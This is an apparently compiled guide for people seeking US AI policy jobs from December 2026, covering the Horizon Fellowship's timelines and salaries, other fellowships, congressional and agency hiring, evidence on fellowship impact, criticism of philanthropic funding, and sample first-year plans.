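The Horizon Fellowship places specialists in AI, biotechnology and other new technologies in federal agencies, congressional offices and think tanks. Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026) reprints the call for the 2027 round, which closed to applications on 30 August 2026. Horizon assesses candidates through written questions, interviews, reference checks and a short paid work test. It planned to make most offers by the end of November. Fellows train remotely and part-time from January to March, so they can keep their current jobs. They look for a host office in April and May, when Horizon provides introductions and interview practice. They typically start in the summer.

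Even the fast route therefore takes 9 to 12 months from the deadline to the first day of work. The last two rounds closed at the end of August. If Horizon keeps to that calendar, someone who discovers the program in December 2026 will have to apply by August 2027 and start in summer 2028, about six months before the new Congress ends. That delay slightly improves the case for law school. On Kokotajlo's spring forecast, a fellow who starts in mid-2028 has about a 77% chance of starting work before transformative AI arrives, compared with 87% for a start in mid-2027. For law school to match the fellowship, the degree then has to make a graduate about 1.3 times as influential as the fellow, down from 1.5.

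| Level | Typical background | Base salary | Length | Possible hosts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Junior fellow | Under 3 years of full-time work, no PhD | $78,000 | 6 months | Think tanks only |
| Fellow | 3 or more years of relevant work, or a PhD | $130,000 | 12 months, renewable | Agencies, Congress, think tanks |
| Senior fellow | 12 or more years of work, including extensive leadership | $190,000 or more | 12 months, renewable | Agencies, Congress, think tanks |

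Everyone also gets $17,000 in place of benefits and $3,000 for professional development. Applicants don't need policy experience, but competitive ones can show that they know their technology from a job, research, coursework or serious self-study. Final-year students can apply if they can start full-time work by August 2027, according to the Horizon Institute for Public Service.

The restriction on junior fellows is easy to miss. A new graduate can't use this fellowship to get into Congress or an agency, and will have to look for another job after six months at a think tank. This adds a step before government, but 80,000 Hours thinks junior think tank jobs are particularly good preparation for it.

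Salaries have risen since 2023, when most fellows earned $105,000 and junior fellows $70,000. In The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* (2023), Horizon's executive director, Remco Zwetsloot, said the program tries not to pay so much that it attracts people who would later refuse a government salary. Fellows who hope to stay should find out early what their host could pay them, because $130,000 is far above the starting pay for a civil servant with a master's degree.

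### Faster and smaller programs

In July 2026 Horizon recruited for a quicker program, the AI Rapid Response Fellowship, which puts experienced people into executive branch offices to work on AI security. *Horizon Institute for Public Service AI Rapid Response Fellowship 2026 (Funded)* (Ogar, 2026) lists pay of $170,000 to $200,000 or more for fellows, who typically have at least two to six years of relevant experience, and pay starting at $250,000 for senior fellows, who typically have 10 to 15 years or more. All must be US citizens. The higher pay fits the program's purpose of filling a shortage of expertise at once rather than starting people on public service careers.

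Placements were to begin "as soon as possible", with no fixed date, and some of the host offices require security clearances. The listing appeared on 3 July and the deadline was 22 July, so candidates needed an up-to-date résumé and willing referees. Anyone interested now would have to wait for another round.

Other programs help people prepare for a policy job. The Horizon Institute for Public Service runs its Career Accelerator online from September to May. Its *Apply by 6/21 for Horizon’s AI policy Career Accelerator (virtual Sept-May)* (2026) recommends the program to mid-career professionals who need money and contacts during a transition of 3 to 12 months, academics who want to try policy projects alongside their research, and policy professionals who are new to AI. In GovAI's three-month fellowship in Washington, participants research a question of their choice under expert guidance.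 Applications for the coming winter closed on 12 July, according to GovAI's *DC Winter Fellowship 2027*.

All four deadlines fell between 21 June and 30 August. Someone aiming for the 2027 rounds should have a writing sample and recommenders ready by June.

### Direct hiring in Congress

Congressional offices hire all year. A common path is to join the personal staff of a member who is active on AI and move to a committee later. 80,000 Hours also describes skipping the junior jobs by first building expertise in industry, research or another part of government.

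New graduates often get in through an internship. The guide *Congressional internships* describes an internship as a credential that offices value when filling entry-level jobs, and as a source of the contacts that drive much of the hiring. In *How I got an entry level role in Congress*, a staffer recalls interning for a committee and a nonprofit before graduating. A legislative director, usually the second most senior person in a member's office, was later willing to push the staffer's résumé, though the staffer also partly credits luck and timing. People without such a contact need to meet people, and 80,000 Hours says it is not unusual for someone breaking into a new part of Washington to have 20 to 30 informal conversations.

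Few of these jobs are about AI alone. In October 2026, no member of the House appeared to have a personal staffer who worked only on AI, according to Irwin (2026), in *Rep. Nathaniel Moran is hiring a dedicated AI staffer*. House committees do have some technical experts who specialise in AI.

Moran, a Texas Republican, is recruiting a fellow to work only on AI during the Congress that opens in January. He wants someone with expertise in AI, policy research or national security. His office already has bills for the fellow to work on, including one that would require leading AI companies to report dangerous capabilities and security breaches. But Moran will be in the minority, and he doesn't sit on the committees that handle the main AI bills. Irwin reports that other members may create similar posts.

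Committee jobs are important but scarce. House committees employed 1,170 people across all subjects in 2023, down from 2,233 in 1992 (Lenhart, 2026, *Congressional Staffing Is the Biggest Tech Policy Problem No One Talks About*). Lenhart, a former congressional aide, gives an example of what committee staff can do. Over 16 months, a House subcommittee investigating competition among technology companies collected nearly 1.3 million documents and interviewed more than 240 people.

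The election will probably change who gets committee jobs more than how many there are. The majority party hires most committee staff, although a 1970 law reserves a share of the professional posts for the minority, so from January Democrats will choose most of the House's few AI experts. Republican aides who lose committee posts will probably apply for other Republican jobs, which will make those harder for newcomers to get. Lenhart points out that the priorities announced by Hakeem Jeffries, the likely next Speaker, include no plan to rebuild committee staff.

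Applicants with Democratic ties should contact newly elected members and incoming committee chairs now, in December and January, rather than wait for next summer's fellowship deadlines. 80,000 Hours says the Senate Commerce Committee is particularly active on AI, and also recommends the appropriations committees, whose effect on AI policy people tend to overlook. Despite its name, the House Judiciary subcommittee with "Artificial Intelligence" in its title deals mostly with copyright and patents.

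### Agencies and state governments

80,000 Hours generally advises against a low-level civil service job as a first step into AI policy, because promotion is slow. It makes exceptions for people who are already fairly senior civil servants or who bring a lot of career capital from elsewhere.

Recent changes strengthen that advice. In August 2025 the government rescinded the rules for the Presidential Management Fellows program, which had brought people with graduate degrees into the civil service, according to PolicyRisk's *Government Fixes Typo in Ending Elite Intern Program* (2025). In February 2026 the administration finalised a rule that makes it easier to dismiss civil servants whose work influences policy. The rule affects about 50,000 people, or 2% of the federal workforce, according to the Economic Policy Institute's *OPM finalizes regulation enabling firing federal employees for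 political reasons*. Unions are challenging it in court. If it survives, the civil service jobs closest to policy will lose much of the security that made a slow career there attractive.

A junior post can still be a good choice if the office works directly on AI. Someone who helps administer chip export controls, for example, puts AI policy into practice from the start. Engineers can also consider the US Tech Force, a federal recruiting drive for technology workers. FedManager's *OPM Finalizes Student Hiring Rule; Tech Force Offers Coming Soon* reported that the first offers were expected from March 2026. Applicants should ask how much contact with policy a job involves.

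State governments are another option for people who can't get a federal job or don't want to wait for one. 80,000 Hours says states act much faster than the federal government and have less competitive jobs, and it recommends looking at California, New York, Texas, Florida and Washington. Congress could override state AI rules, but experience in state government would still count when applying for federal jobs.

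### How much the fellowships help

The Horizon Institute for Public Service reports that nearly 100% of its fellows find a host and that over 90% of its alumni have moved into full-time policy or government jobs. The program is small. Its job advertisement, *Senior Program Associate*, lists more than 80 fellows placed since 2022 and another 35 in the 2026 group.

Both percentages exclude applicants Horizon rejected, so they don't measure the chance of getting in. Horizon's call for the 2027 round gives no acceptance rate or number of applicants. GovAI's figure of about one place per 200 applications shows that such programs can be very selective, but Horizon's rate could be quite different.

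In 2025 the Horizon Institute for Public Service reported that 100% of its alumni had gone on to policy jobs, public service or graduate programs. Horizon has since reported "over 90%" without mentioning graduate programs, so the lower figure may not mean that results got worse.

A harder problem is that nobody knows what the fellows would have done without the fellowship. Horizon selects people who know their subject and want to work in policy, and some of them would have found policy jobs without help. Suppose 90 of every 100 fellows end up in policy, and so do 60 of every 100 applicants who narrowly missed a place. The fellowship would then account for about 30 policy careers for every 100 fellows, not 90. These numbers are invented, but Horizon could collect the real ones by following up with its unsuccessful finalists. It could also check whether fellows get their jobs sooner, which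 matters a great deal if advanced AI is only a few years away.

Founders Pledge's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, an evaluation written for donors, doesn't fill the gap. Founders Pledge interviewed several current and former fellows, who all felt that Horizon had meaningfully influenced their decision to enter public service. But Founders Pledge thought it was "too early to confidently evaluate" Horizon's effect on their careers, and the evaluation mentions no interviews with rejected applicants.

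There is still good reason to think the program helps some people a lot. While recruiting for a think tank in 2019, Zwetsloot found that technical experts with no policy experience were risky to hire, and that it was often easier to hire policy people and teach them the basics of AI. A fellowship lets an office try out an engineer at little cost, after someone else has trained them. A former Senate aide who already knows the people hiring probably gains much less.

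### Criticism of outside funding

In October 2023 Politico reported that Open Philanthropy, Horizon's first funder, was paying the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks (summarised in Lazzaro, 2023, *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington*). The three senators leading work on AI legislation with Chuck Schumer, then the majority leader, each had one of these fellows. Another fellow had come to Senator Richard Blumenthal's office directly from OpenAI. Critics feared that this network would draw Congress towards long-term risks and away from immediate rules for technology companies.

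Zwetsloot told The Chronicle of Philanthropy the following month that Open Philanthropy had been "really hands-off". He said Horizon takes no policy positions and lets fellows and their hosts choose the work. It also refuses money from donors who want to use the fellowship to influence particular policies.

In July 2024 Senator Ted Cruz began investigating how agencies used the Intergovernmental Personnel Act, a 1970 law that lets outside organisations pay some executive branch staff (Axios' *Scoop* (2024)). Later that year he asked the Justice Department to look into whether GovAI, which is based in Britain, should have registered as a foreign agent (Senate Commerce Committee's *Cruz Calls Out Potentially Illegal Foreign Influence on U.S. AI Policy* (2024)). Ho, Martin and O'Connell (2024) describe temporary assignments under the 1970 law as a response to a severe shortage of experts in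 government.

The Washington Examiner article *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* (November 2025) reported that Good Ventures, a foundation run by the same donors as Open Philanthropy, had given Horizon $11.8 million in 2023. Tim Stretton of the Project on Government Oversight called the placements a conflict of interest. Horizon replied that its fellows and donors hold a range of political views. The newspaper counted nine fellows who had worked in Republican congressional offices and six who had worked in Democratic ones.

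That split is good evidence that Horizon doesn't serve one party. It is weaker evidence against the complaint about long-term risks, because a funder can influence a debate by paying for more people with a particular interest, without telling them what to do. The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) returned to the subject in April. Fellows should expect to explain who pays them. Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, also funds 80,000 Hours, so 80,000 Hours' praise for fellowships is not an independent check on Horizon.

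### Citizenship, clearances and party ties

Horizon requires only that fellows be eligible to work in the United States, but non-citizens can expect to look mainly at think tanks. Some congressional jobs accept green card holders, though 80,000 Hours warns that these jobs are even harder for green card holders to get.

A security clearance can take up most of the time that a fast route saves. At the Department of Homeland Security's intelligence office, the process takes three to four months on average and can take up to a year, according to its *Security Clearance Process*, and candidates must finish it before receiving a final offer. Complicated finances or foreign contacts can lengthen the check, so applicants with either should also apply for jobs that need no clearance.

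A first job in Congress usually ties someone to a party, so applicants should choose it with later jobs in mind. Conservatives have some programs of their own. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, runs a Conservative AI Policy Fellowship and, with Horizon, a workshop where participants can meet hiring managers (Horizon Institute for Public Service's *AI Innovation Security Policy Workshop* (2026)). People whose party is out of power often work for a while at research contractors such as RAND, which do studies for federal agencies.

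### Three realistic first years

Suppose that three US citizens start looking in December 2026 and none of them has applied anywhere yet.

A student who graduates in May 2027 should apply now for a summer internship in Congress and for entry-level jobs that start after it. If the internship leads to a job, the graduate could be on a member's personal staff by autumn. Applying to Horizon in August is also sensible, but that placement would start in summer 2028, at a think tank. By then, a graduate working in a personal office might be close to moving into legislative work. Direct hiring is the faster way into government for this person, though many who try it will still be looking for a job at the end of the year.

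An engineer with five years' experience qualifies for Horizon's middle level, but is also too late for a 2027 placement. The engineer will probably spend most of the first year preparing alongside the current job by taking a short governance course, writing a few articles on a technical subject that policymakers need to understand, and talking to a lot of people. The Career Accelerator could provide support from September. By December 2027 a successful applicant would have an offer from Horizon and about six months left to wait. A post like Moran's could bring the move forward by a year, and so could another Rapid Response round if the engineer has worked on security.

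Someone who recently left government can move much faster because they know how an agency or committee works, have former colleagues to call and may still hold a clearance. A former Democratic committee aide could be back in the House within a few months and spend most of 2027 working on bills. Those new to AI can start applying after a six-day course and some focused reading. A former Biden appointee has the same advantages in Congress but little chance of another political appointment before January 2029, while a former Republican official will find more openings in the executive branch.
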